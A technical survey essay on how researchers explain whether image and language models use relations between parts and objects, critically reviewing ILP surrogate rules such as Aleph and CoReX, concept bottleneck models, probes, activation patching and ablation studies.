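An inductive logic programming system learns from positive examples, negative examples and background facts about both. Suppose a classifier has sorted four pictures as follows:

| Picture | Classifier's answer | Parts | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | teapot | spout, handle | spout right of handle |
| 2 | teapot | spout, handle, lid | spout right of handle, lid above handle |
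| 3 | vase | spout, handle | spout left of handle |
| 4 | vase | handle, flowers | flowers above handle |

The teapots are the positive examples $E^+$, the vases are the negative examples $E^-$, and the last two columns are the background facts $B$. The system looks for a set of rules $H$ such that

$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^-$$

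where $\models$ means "logically implies". In other words, the facts and rules together should imply "teapot" for pictures 1 and 2 but not for pictures 3 and 4.

Aleph, a widely used system of this kind, starts with one positive example, say picture 2, and writes the most specific rule that fits it, with every known fact about the picture as a condition. It then tries dropping conditions. "Teapot if there is a spout and a handle" is too general, because it also covers picture 3. "Teapot if there is a lid" doesn't cover picture 1. "Teapot if the spout is right of the handle" covers both teapots and neither vase, so Aleph keeps it, removes the covered examples from its list, and starts again with any that are left. If it can't find a general rule for an example, it adds the example to the theory as a special case.

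Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) present the teapot rule in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* and point out that it holds only for teapots that face right, so others would need another rule. Because the examples are labelled with the classifier's answers, right or wrong, the rules describe the classifier and not teapots in general.

### Swapping patches

LIME-Aleph, the method of Rabold and colleagues, explains one picture at a time:

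1. LIME scores the patches of the picture, and the method keeps the few with the highest scores.
2. The method notes the colour of each patch and checks which relations from a fixed list hold between the patches.
3. For every relation it finds, it swaps the two patches in the picture.
4. It runs the classifier on the new picture, which becomes a positive example if the probability of the class reaches a threshold and a negative example otherwise.
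5. Aleph learns a rule from these examples and the original picture.

Rabold and colleagues tried this on small pictures of coloured squares on a red background, laid out on an 8 by 8 grid. They trained a convolutional network to recognise pictures with a green square left of a blue one, and it classified 93.47% of the validation pictures correctly. For one picture, which the network put in the class with probability 89.83%, they kept three patches (there were two squares, so the third was background) and set the threshold at 80%. This gave three positive and four negative examples. Aleph found the rule that a green square must be left of a blue square, which fits all seven.

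The seven examples are limited evidence because they came from at most four different pictures, the original and three swaps. Three patches form only three pairs, and the method makes the same swap for "A is left of B" as for "B is right of A". The pictures are still enough to show that the network needs more than the presence of both squares.

The learned rule may not be enough to exclude a shortcut, such as checking only whether the green square is in the left half. Aleph could not have learned a rule describing that shortcut, because its facts covered only colours and six relations between patches. The method might therefore have reported "left of" even if the network had used the shortcut. The network's high accuracy on pictures with randomly placed squares is better evidence against the shortcut than the learned rule is.

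In another experiment, the network had to recognise towers, which are stacks with a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square above it in either order. The network reached 98.70% accuracy, but the explanation was less successful. With three patches, Aleph's rule required only that the cyan square stand on another square, and it fitted 9 of the 11 examples. A stack of green, cyan and blue, from bottom to top, satisfies this rule but is not a tower. With four patches, the rule required the cyan square to be somewhere above the blue one and left out the green square. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that both rules are too general.

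LIME-Aleph's strength is that it changes the relation between two objects while keeping both in the picture. This is hard to do in a photograph. In the grid world, a swap produces another ordinary picture, but swapping the patches that contain a teapot's handle and spout would leave cut edges and parts that no longer join the pot. The classifier might then reject the picture because it looks damaged. Rabold and colleagues expected this problem, since the parts of real objects have irregular outlines, and suggested first locating the parts with relevance scores from inside the network. Finzel and colleagues located parts this way, but their method no longer swaps them.

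### From patches to concepts inside the network

*Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021) was an intermediate step. It located concepts from a human-made list, computed the relations between them and passed both to Aleph. It also introduced the Picasso dataset of face collages, in which one class has the eyes, nose and mouth in their usual places and the other has them swapped. The features in both classes come from the same photographs, so a network can't separate the classes by checking which features are present.

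CoReX, the method of Finzel and colleagues, takes its concepts from the network itself. It uses concept relevance propagation, an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation. The extension assumes that each filter in a convolutional layer (the set of weights that produces one feature map) responds to one concept. To find out where concept $c$ matters in a picture, it lets relevance flow back only through the units of that filter:

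$$R_{i \leftarrow k}(c) = \delta_{kc} \, R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

The factor $\delta_{kc}$ is 1 if unit $k$ belongs to filter $c$ and 0 otherwise. The rest of the formula is the usual rule for passing relevance from unit $k$ to unit $i$, which applies unchanged in the layers below. This produces a separate heatmap for each concept. The filter's total relevance, which can be negative, measures how much the concept contributed to the output.

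CoReX does this for the last convolutional layer and drops concepts whose relevance is below a threshold. It draws a polygon around the area that each remaining concept highlights, and computes which of 24 spatial relations hold between the polygons. For instance, one concept is right of another if the centre of its polygon is further to the right. Other relations cover compass directions, overlap, containment, closeness and whether one concept is between two others. Aleph then learns rules from these facts and the network's outputs for several hundred images.

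The rules identify concepts by number. The teapot rule that applied to the most pictures was "concept 27 is above concept 311". To turn this into a sentence about lids or spouts, a person has to look at the pictures in which each filter had the most relevance and decide what they have in common. *LLEXICORP* (2025) gives this job to a language model and instructs it to consider whether the highlighted area shows the concept itself or only something that often appears with it, such as a camel in pictures of sand. A rule about a spout and a handle would be misleading if one of its filters responded to tabletops instead.

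Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on four datasets. Fidelity is the share of pictures on which the rules and the network give the same answer. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the network's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Dataset | Classes | Network's F1 on test pictures | Fidelity of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso | Normal and scrambled faces | 0.99 | 0.986–0.998 |
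| Adience | Photographs labelled female and male | 0.87 | 0.998–1.000 |
| ImageNet | Teapots and vases | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| PathMNIST | Cancerous and healthy bowel tissue | 0.97 | 0.998–1.000 |

Where there are two figures, the lowest and highest come from separate experiments on the network's training and test pictures.

### What high fidelity shows

The fidelity of 0.986 or more appears to come from the same pictures that Aleph learned the rules from, so it is not strong support for them. The figures correspond to at most seven disagreements in sets of 331 to 500 pictures, the sizes of the sets that Aleph received. For the test pictures, Aleph learned new rules from those pictures. Since it keeps adding rules and special cases until it has covered every positive example, close agreement on the pictures it learned from is almost guaranteed.

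There are also so many possible rules that some relation between filters is likely to fit almost any small group of pictures by accident. For the teapots and vases, 498 of the network's 512 filters passed the relevance threshold. These form 247,506 ordered pairs, each of which can stand in several relations, and there were only 331 pictures. The most widely applicable teapot rule is unlikely to be an accident, though, because it covered 97 of about 160 teapots and at most one vase.

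In the scrambled-faces example, however, the rules are hard to read as an account of how the network recognises a face. The rule that applied to the most training pictures covered only 44 of about 250 faces, and 89 combinations of rules each applied to just one picture. A single rule such as "the eyes are above the mouth" might have been enough to recognise a large share of the normal faces. The rules may be this fragmented because a filter can pass the threshold in one face and not in the next.

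Very different sets of rules can also have the same fidelity. Finzel and colleagues repeated their experiments with Popper, another inductive logic programming system, under two sets of constraints on the form of the rules:

| Rules for teapots learned by | Concepts in the rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph | 10 | 0.997 |
| Popper, concepts first | 3 | 1.000 |
| Popper, relations first | 370 | 1.000 |

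These three sets of rules reproduce the same network's outputs almost perfectly, except that Popper's fidelity fell to between 0.846 and 0.890 on the scrambled faces. But they can't all correctly describe which concepts the network uses. In another test, Finzel and colleagues found a rule that relied on a border at the edge of one photograph. They barred Aleph from using that concept, and the new rules covered every earlier example except that photograph. This is useful for someone who wants sensible rules, but it also shows how easily one explanation can replace another without a loss of fidelity.

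A spatial relation in a CoReX rule does not necessarily mean that the network uses the arrangement of the parts. The single condition "concept 27 is above concept 311" also requires both concepts to be present, while requiring their presence alone takes two conditions. A system that prefers short rules may therefore choose the relation even when the arrangement adds nothing. Suppose that lids are above bases in all the teapot pictures and that vases have no lids. "The lid is above the base" is then true of the same pictures as "there is a lid and a base". CoReX never tests the network on a teapot with its lid underneath, so it cannot determine which of the two the network requires.

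### Masking the concepts in the rules

Finzel and colleagues also tested whether the network needs the concepts in the rules. They first masked the irrelevant concepts, the ones below the threshold, by setting their filters to zero. Then they masked the concepts in Aleph's rules as well. The table shows the network's F1 in both cases:

| Pictures | Concepts in the rules | F1, irrelevant concepts masked | F1, rule concepts masked too |
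|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, training | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Faces, test | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Female or male, test | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots or vases, training | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bowel tissue, test | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The drop on the faces is large. If half of the test pictures are normal faces, a network that always predicts "normal" has an F1 of 0.67, so the masked network may have lost all ability to tell the classes apart. This is good evidence that some of the masked concepts matter. A stricter comparison would mask the same number of relevant concepts that do not appear in the rules. Without it, we can't tell whether masking any other 44 relevant filters would do similar damage.

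On the teapots, masking all ten concepts in the rules left the network's F1 at 1.000, so the network evidently does not need them, even though the rules predict its answers almost perfectly. It may still use them when they are available. The 488 other relevant concepts could have compensated for their absence, and F1 would stay the same if the network became less confident but gave the same answers. On the tissue pictures, the concepts in the rules seem to matter even less than the supposedly irrelevant ones. Masking 1,367 irrelevant concepts lowered F1 from 0.971 to 0.937, and also masking seven concepts from the rules left it unchanged.

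Fidelity was a poor guide to which concepts the network depends on. Among the training sets, the faces had the lowest fidelity and by far the largest fall in F1 when concepts were masked, while the tissue pictures had a fidelity of 1.000 and a fall of 0.0001. The numbers of masked concepts differ too much for an exact comparison, but high fidelity clearly didn't ensure that masking would have much effect.

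Even the result on the faces is evidence only about concepts, not about the relations between them. Masking the filter for mouths would lower the accuracy of a network that checks whether the mouth is below the nose, but also of one that checks whether the mouth is in the bottom third of the picture. Both networks could do well on the collages, which show faces from the front with the features either in their normal places or swapped. Moving all the features up together would help tell the two networks apart.

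CoReX lets users forbid a relation in the rules, which makes Aleph search for other rules but doesn't change the network. The fidelity of the new rules shows whether the network's answers can be predicted without that relation, but not whether the network uses it.

### Ratings from bird experts

Finzel and colleagues asked four bird experts to rate explanations of bird classifications. The experts gave higher scores to explanations that combined highlighted concepts with relations described in words than to explanations that used only one of the two. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce), was 0.44 overall, 0.70 for sparrows and 0.18 for blackbirds.

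Finzel and colleagues adopt thresholds that class anything below 0.67 as low agreement, so only the sparrow ratings reach moderate agreement. With four raters, one unusual person can also change the result considerably. The preference for combined explanations is believable, since words can state a relation and a picture can show where the parts are. But the experts judged how useful the explanations seemed, so their ratings are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

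### Relations that nobody tested

More recently, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) applied similar ideas to larger datasets in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*. Their method looks for sets of patches that keep the classifier's score at 90% or more of the original when everything else is blurred, and that contain no smaller set that would do the same. It then names the patches by matching them with similar pictures in which people have labelled the parts. On average, 84.28% of the transferred labels were right. Finally, it searches for a short list of rules that together cover as many pictures of the class as possible.

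These rules can include relations such as "left of", "above" and "adjacent to". In an example from Rathore and Tadepalli, a rule that requires a bird's head and body might cover 19% of the pictures, while "the head is above the body" might cover 54%. The first rule covers only pictures where the head and body alone were enough, while the second also covers pictures where the classifier needed the head, body and tail. The higher figure therefore does not mean that the relation is more important than the parts.

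The blurring tests whether the parts are sufficient, but the relations are only read off from the parts' positions. "Above" was the most prominent relation in the results, which we would expect for upright birds whether or not the classifier uses their posture. Rathore and Tadepalli caution that their rules are not surrogate models, since the same rule might hold for several classes.

All these methods can find only relations that someone listed in advance. LIME-Aleph used six relations and CoReX uses 24, all spatial. If a network compares the colours or sizes of two objects, CoReX must either miss this or report a spatial relation that happens to correlate with it. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, try to do without a list. Their system, γILP, learns rules from pictures and invents its own names for relations. γILP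 is itself a classifier and doesn't explain an existing one, but a similar method could in principle be trained on another network's outputs.

γILP groups similar objects into clusters and learns rules with blanks where the relations should be, such as "positive if [blank](V, R)". A language model then looks at the objects in clusters V and R and fills in the blank. One test used pictures of coloured shapes that had to contain two pairs of objects, with the same shape within each pair. One pair also had to match in colour, and the other had to differ. The system's best accuracy in ten runs was 75%. Its final rule was "two objects have the same shape and different colours", which covers every positive picture but also some negative ones, because it leaves out the matching pair. On two easier tasks, finding a red object and finding a triangle, the best accuracy was 100%.

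While γILP is learning, it treats the invented relation as true whenever the picture contains an object from each of the two clusters, regardless of how those objects are related. If one cluster holds red triangles and the other blue triangles, the system has learned "there is a red triangle and a blue triangle". The language model adds the comparison of shape and colour when it describes what the clusters have in common. Gao and colleagues leave spatial relations to future work.

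### Models that must answer from stated relations

Fidelity would not be an issue if the model itself used the rules to make its predictions. A concept bottleneck model first lists the concepts in a picture and then predicts the label from that list alone. *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (2025) presents a model that computes the label from logical rules about the listed concepts. These rules can combine concepts that are present or absent, but they contain no relations between concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) includes links between concepts, but these represent dependencies, such as one facial feature helping to predict another, rather than how the concepts are arranged in the picture.

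A relation can still enter such a model as part of a concept. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses rules that experts write to justify a label, and one of its concepts for identifying bees is "pollen on the hind legs". The logic treats this relation between pollen and legs as a single true-or-false fact, so the rule cannot show whether the model detected pollen on the hind legs specifically or anywhere on the bee.

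Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, make the relations explicit. They use existing models that process both pictures and text, without further training. Such a model looks at a picture and a question and writes up to five triplets, such as "(pancake, is on, plate)", with a number for the importance of each. The picture is then withheld, and the model answers from the question and the triplets. It computes the probabilities for the next word $y$ separately for each triplet $r_k$ and multiplies them:

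$$p(y) \propto \prod_{k} p(y \mid r_k, q)^{s_k}$$

Here $q$ is the question and the part of the answer written so far, and $s_k$ is the importance of triplet $k$, scaled so that the values sum to 1. A word gets a high probability only if the triplets broadly support it.

To test how much the answers depend on the triplets, Yamaguchi and Nishida replaced them with triplets from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, or with random ones written for other inputs. They compared this with a model that lists separate concepts and with one that writes out its reasoning but can still see the picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, using Qwen3-VL-8B:

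| What the model answers from | Its own text | Text from Gemini 3 Flash | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and the picture | 52.0 | 55.7 | 26.1 |
| List of concepts | 46.7 | 48.2 | 24.1 |
| Triplets | 55.0 | 59.3 | 12.4 |

The triplets clearly affect the answers, and more so than a list of concepts does. This is stronger evidence than the fidelity of a surrogate because it comes from changing what the model uses. But random triplets change the objects as well as the relations. A sharper test would change "left of" to "right of" in one triplet and keep the objects the same. The closest comparison in the paper replaced triplets with concepts and kept the rest of the method, which lowered accuracy from 53% to 49%, a difference of four questions in a sample of 100.

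The bottleneck also lowers accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B got 60.7% right when it answered directly from the picture. Gemma3-12B fell from 44.2% to 17.4% with the bottleneck. Captions got much worse in some models because describing a picture in a few triplets leaves out most of the detail.

A larger problem is that the model may have chosen the answer before the bottleneck. One question in the paper is what type of food is on top of the plate near the fork. The model wrote "(pancake, is located near, fork)", "(pancake, has on top, butter)" and "(pancake, is on, plate)". Every triplet contains "pancake", so in the last step the model had little to do except repeat it. If the model used the positions of the fork and the plate to choose the right food, it did so while processing the image and writing the triplets, which the method doesn't explain.

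## Finding relations inside a model by probing and intervention

To find out how Qwen3-VL-8B picked out the pancake, researchers would have to examine its activations and distinguish between encoding a relation and using it. A model encodes a relation if its activations contain enough information to tell whether the relation holds. It uses the relation only if its output also depends on that information. A model can encode a relation without using it. For example, a classifier that outputs yes whenever a green and a blue block are both present may well encode where each block is, because it has to find them, but its output doesn't depend on their order.

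### Reading relations off the activations

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from another model's activations. If $h$ is the list of activations in some layer, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property answers yes when

$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

Researchers fit the probe's parameters $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples, the activations encode that property.

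But the probe may do part of the computation itself. Suppose one unit records the green block's column, $c_g$, and another the blue block's, $c_b$. A probe that gives these units weights of −1 and +1 computes $c_b - c_g$, which is positive whenever green is left of blue. The probe would be perfectly accurate even if no later part of the model compared the two columns.

A probe can also be accurate because the input states the answer. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes for "above", "below", "left" and "right" on 10,000 sentences such as "the watch is to the right of the radio", and they were accurate in many layers of a small Llama model. Since every sentence names its relation, a probe could succeed by detecting a word such as "right". The study also changed activations along the directions its probes had found, which is a better test of whether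 the model uses those directions.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used sentences that fit any relation, such as "The word A relates to B". They took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a database of English words, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They trained probes to tell the five groups apart. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

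| Relation of the second word to the first | Example | Probe's best accuracy | Net switch to this relation after adding features | Pairs lost after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | happy, joyful | 74% | 66% | 24% |
| Opposite | happy, sad | 98% | 79% | 62% |
| More general | dog, animal | 75% | 69% | 35% |
| More specific | dog, beagle | 84% | 75% | 41% |

The last two columns come from experiments with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 32,768. For each relation, Diera and Scherp chose the 256 features with the largest weights in the probe. They added these features to unrelated pairs and removed them from related ones. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

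These numbers measure how the probe's answers changed, not what Llama would have written. The researchers had chosen the features by their weight in the probe, so changing them predictably affected the probe more than changing random ones did. Diera and Scherp limit their claims accordingly.

They also reversed the order of the words, which should swap "more general" and "more specific". Llama's accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for pairs with the more general word second, and from 89% to 65% for pairs with the more specific word second. The probe had therefore learned something besides the direction of the relation.

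### Swapping two objects and copying activations

To find out whether a model uses the information it encodes, researchers have to change its activations and observe how the output changes. The simplest change is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over other inputs. The component is often an attention head, a part of a transformer that selects earlier positions in the input and copies information from them. Ablation can show that the output depends on a head, but not what information the head carries.

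Activation patching is more specific. It needs two inputs with different correct answers, one called clean and the other corrupted. Researchers run the model on the clean input and store its activations. They then run it on the corrupted input, but replace the activations at one place with the stored ones. To see how far this restores the clean answer, they measure

$$M = \text{logit}(\text{clean answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{corrupted answer})$$

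where a logit is the model's raw score for an answer. If $M$ becomes positive, the patch has changed the model's preference.

Patching can only find information that differs between the two inputs. If a pair differs in its objects as well as their arrangement, a head that carries the name of an object will look like one that carries the relation. Telling them apart requires a pair with the same objects in swapped positions, as in the edited pictures of LIME-Aleph. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studied left, right, above and below in five models, points out that unmodified photographs cannot currently supply pairs that differ in exactly one factor.

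*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) tests models on pairs of examples, each a picture with a question such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" Between the two examples, the objects either trade places in the picture while the question stays the same, or trade roles in the question while the picture stays the same. Both changes reverse the correct answer. One LLaVA model answered 88.85% of questions about photographs correctly, but it got both examples in a pair right only 78.31% of the time when the objects traded places and 81.03% when they traded roles.

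The researchers then patched three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using only pairs the models got right. When the objects had traded places, patching the image positions in the early layers restored the clean answer. Patching the words for the two objects in the question worked best in the middle layers, and patching the last position before the answer worked best in the late layers. When the objects had traded roles, patching the image had no effect, because the model processes the picture before the question, so the picture's activations were identical in both runs.

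Replacing all the image activations in an early layer is almost the same as replacing the picture, so its success says little. The change with depth is more informative, because it suggests that the model attaches each object's location to the word for that object. Song and colleagues tested this directly. For each location $\pi$, such as "left", they calculated

$$\text{ID}_\pi = \text{average of } (h_o - \mu_o) \text{ over objects } o \text{ at } \pi$$

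where $h_o$ is the activation at the word for object $o$ and $\mu_o$ is the average activation for objects of that kind. If the square was on the left and the triangle on the right, they added $\text{ID}_{\text{right}} - \text{ID}_{\text{left}}$ at "square" and the opposite at "triangle". The picture and the question stayed the same. In the most responsive layer, 75.0%, 93.8% and 87.5% of the three models' answers flipped. Random changes of the same size had much weaker effects. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) made similar changes while models answered questions about 100 real photographs, and swapped their left and right answers well above the chance rate.

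This is much stronger evidence of use than a probe's accuracy. It also suggests that a model can use "left of" without an internal feature for it. Song and colleagues found separate information about each object's location and its role in the question, and they think the model compares the locations according to the roles. Strengthening the role information made the models more consistent. Pixtral, for example, answered both questions in a role-swapped pair about photographs correctly 72.3% of the time, up from 69.1%.

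Swapping the two locations, like swapping two blocks in a picture, can't rule out that the model only checks whether the square is in the left half. This shortcut fails in some of the scenes with three objects, where an object in the middle may be left or right of the object it is compared with. A direct test would be to shift the square's location from left to middle and the triangle's from middle to right. A model that compares the locations should keep its answer.

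### Matching objects or matching relations

A relation need not be spatial. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models a task that psychologists use with children, adults and apes. The model sees two sample pictures with the same made-up name, such as "XXX", and has to say which of two other pictures is also an XXX. The samples share a pattern, such as small-large-small, but contain different objects. One candidate, the relational match, repeats the pattern with new objects. The other, the object match, reuses objects from the samples in a different pattern.

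Neither choice is strictly wrong, so the researchers report how often a model picks the relational match. They built 729 trials from 25 combinations of colour and size patterns and showed each trial in both orders to cancel any preference for "Image A" or "Image B".

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always picked the relational match. GPT-5.4-mini did so 32% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 43%, but these figures rose to 83% and nearly 100% when the models wrote out their reasoning. Larger models in the same family usually did better. In the Gemma 4 family, the rate rose from 26.3% in the smallest model to 100% in the largest. These patterns were easy for the best models, but when the samples had only their number of objects in common, GPT-5.4 picked the relational match 82.5% of the time.

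In the original task, the object match mixed different shapes, while every other picture had only one kind. A model could have used this difference to find the relational match without detecting the pattern. Minegishi and colleagues removed the difference and retested six models. Their rates changed by less than two percentage points.

To see what each layer encodes, they measured how similar the activations for the four pictures were. In the early layers of two mid-sized Qwen models, the samples' activations were closer to those of the object match. In later layers, they were closer to those of the relational match, starting about 45% of the way through the 4-billion-parameter model and 30% of the way through the 9-billion-parameter model. This switch never occurred in the smallest Qwen model, which picked the relational match half of the time.

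The researchers then looked for the heads responsible in Gemma-4-26B. The relational match was Image A in the clean input and Image B in the corrupted input. They copied one head's activation at a time from the corrupted run into the clean one. Most heads made almost no difference. Head 12 in layer 28 shifted the answer most strongly away from the relational match, by 1.02 logits, so they called it a relational head. Head 11 in layer 12 shifted the answer toward the relational match, and they called it an object head. In each of five more models, the strongest relational head was in the second half of the network.

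Finally, they set the relational heads to zero and repeated 30 of the hardest trials in both orders:

| Heads set to zero in Gemma-4-26B | Relational matches, direct answer | Relational matches, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest relational head | 86.7% | 100% |
| Three strongest relational heads | 50% | 100% |

The direct answers clearly depend on these heads, but it is less clear whether the heads carry the relation. The two inputs used to find them contained the same pictures in a different order, so the correct letter changed but the pattern stayed the same. A head that only passes on the letter after the rest of the model has made the comparison would also stand out, and layer 28 is almost the last of the model's 30 layers. A head that weakens whichever answer is ahead would look like an object head.

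The fall to 50% is also hard to explain if object heads and relational heads compete, because removing the relational heads should let the object heads determine the answer and push the rate towards zero. A model that always answered "Image A" would score exactly 50%, because every trial appears in both orders. The ablation may therefore have destroyed the model's ability to report a choice rather than its ability to find the pattern. A better pair of inputs would keep the candidates in place and change the samples so that the other candidate fits their pattern.

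The result with written reasoning is consistent with either interpretation. A model that has written down the pattern in each picture can compare the descriptions and copy the letter from its own text. Minegishi and colleagues leave open how this works inside the model. The result does show that heads that are essential for a direct answer may not be needed once the model reasons in writing, so an explanation of one way of answering does not automatically apply to the other.

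An experiment on ARC-AGI-1 supports the view that these heads do more than pass on a letter. In these puzzles, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, so there is no choice between A and B. The researchers gave 66 puzzles to Gemma-4-26B and 80 to Gemma-4-31B. In both models, zeroing the three strongest relational heads lowered the share of correctly filled cells more than zeroing three random heads. But the patching had shown that most heads do very little, so heads with an equally strong effect on some unrelated task would have made a fairer comparison.

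### Linking each person to the right city

Suppose a text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and that Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. To say where Jose lives, a model has to record the two people and four cities and link each city to the right person by the right relation. Researchers call this linking "binding".

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that two models with 8 billion parameters, from the Llama and Qwen families, keep track of such facts in something like a table:

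| | Column 1: comes from | Column 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Row 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

The rows follow the order in which the text introduces the people, and the columns follow the order in which it introduces the relations. A linear probe could predict a city's row and column almost perfectly from the activation at its name, using only two to five directions in a middle layer.

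Dai and colleagues then moved activations along these directions. They used questions that do not name the relation, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Here the model has to take the column from Perm and the row from Jose. To move an activation $h$ to the next column, they calculated

$$h^* = h + \alpha W^{\top} s$$

where $W$ projects activations onto the probe's directions, $s$ is the average step from one column to the next, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If the example in the question were "Sean to Phoenix", for instance, moving Phoenix to column 2 should make the model favour Berlin over Austin. Across five subject areas, such changes lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the expected one.

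In another test, the researchers moved a city's own activation around the table. The model's logit for that city was highest when the activation was in the correct cell and fell gradually as the activation moved away. Disrupting the activations along the table's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while disrupting them along random directions had little or no effect.

These interventions change who goes with what without changing the text, so they test binding much more directly than masking a name would. They do not show how the model fills in the table or assigns relations to columns. A column is mainly a position in an order, although relations with similar meanings also lay close together.

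The table's directions partly depend on the subject. A probe trained on one subject area often did worse on another, but improved when the researchers shifted the activations to align the two areas. They conclude that the tables have a consistent structure. But their formula computes a separate shift for each cell, which moves the cell's average onto the matching average in the other area, so some improvement was guaranteed. A single shift that worked for the whole table would be better evidence.

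Information about binding could help detect bias. In one test, a text implied that a nurse was male and a chief executive female. The method matched the gender to the right person 94% of the time, compared with 95% when the text followed the stereotype. If a model encoded the right link but still gave the stereotyped answer, the error would have to arise later. Dai and colleagues caution that their texts were artificial and that models may also rely on other cues. They cite earlier studies in which models retrieved linked items through a mixture of position, wording and other mechanisms.

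### Which findings carry over

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for common patterns in four models from three families. A typical problem was "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not" and the answer is True. Changing B to True, and nothing else in the prompt, makes the answer False. The study covered 11 logical rules, and some problems needed an intermediate step.

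The order of processing was the same in every model. Removing information about the facts did the most damage in early layers, removing the logical expression in middle layers, and removing the question in late layers. This held even when the expression came before the facts.

The roles of individual heads were less consistent across models. Chen and colleagues sorted heads by what they attended to, such as heads that attended from the question back to "True" and "False". In the Qwen models, removing heads with these roles lowered accuracy far more than removing other heads. In Llama, removing eight heads did about as much harm as removing more, and the roles were hard to tell apart. Mistral performed much worse whichever heads the researchers removed.

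The analysis used only pairs where a model answered both versions correctly, which was about 75% of pairs for Qwen but only 35% to 40% for Llama and Mistral when the facts came first. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right. Many of Llama's and Mistral's correct answers may therefore be lucky guesses, which could explain why their heads seem to have less distinct roles than Qwen's.

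Even within one model, a head that seems specific to a relation may be more general. Reading "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" makes a language model more likely to complete "The capital of China is" with "Tokyo". Earlier researchers had found heads that contribute to this error and argued that different relations mostly involve different heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B for 19 relations, including capitals, colours and parts of objects. For each relation, they found 80 heads whose removal reduced the error. They also searched for a single set of 80 heads whose removal would reduce the error across all the relations.

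Of these 80 general heads, 75 also turned up in the search for at least one relation, but about 63 would do so by chance, given 19 searches and 1,024 heads in the model. The average overlap is better evidence, since a set for one relation shared about 33 heads with the general set, compared with 6.25 expected by chance.

Removing the general heads also worked at least as well as removing the heads found for the relation in question. On a scale where 1 means the correct answer recovered everything it had lost to the misleading one, the general heads scored 1.46 on average and the relation's own heads scored 1.40. Heads that the searches rarely found scored 0.08. The relation still mattered somewhat, since a set of heads found for one relation worked best on that relation.

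A search restricted to one relation can therefore return heads that perform the same function for many other relations. These heads seem to copy words from earlier in the prompt, and the experiment does not show that they determine a country's capital. Researchers need to test a head on other relations before calling it specific to one.

### Damage, backups and dormant directions

Ablation can mislead because it puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Later layers have learned to work with a certain range of activations, and setting an activation to zero may put it outside that range. The output may then get worse regardless of what information the component carried. Targeted changes can also have side effects. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), mirroring the codes that mark the position of each part of a picture also made the model worse at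 counting, which should not depend on left and right.

Researchers can reduce the damage from ablation by replacing an activation with its average instead of zero, as Chen and colleagues did, or by patching in activations from a real input. They can also compare the result with the effect of changing random heads or directions. If only the chosen change moves the output, and moves it towards a predicted answer, general damage is a poor explanation. Song and colleagues' location changes pass this test, but a drop to chance performance after ablation does not, because general damage could also cause it.

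Conversely, a model may hardly change when it loses a component it normally uses, because other components take over. Zheng and Shi cite earlier evidence of this self-repair. In Gemma-4-26B, zeroing three relational heads did far more damage than zeroing the strongest one, so testing single heads would have underestimated their combined importance. Removing several components at once helps, but researchers may still miss a backup. A small effect from removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it.

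Removing attention heads can even raise a model's score. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, identified heads that became active after models were trained in reasoning, and zeroed 5 to 10 of them. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, while one with 7 billion rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. That rise is only four more correct answers out of 30, so chance may explain much of it, but some of the heads may also have interfered with others. Park and colleagues also found that turning off a model's written reasoning activated a larger set of heads, apparently to compensate.

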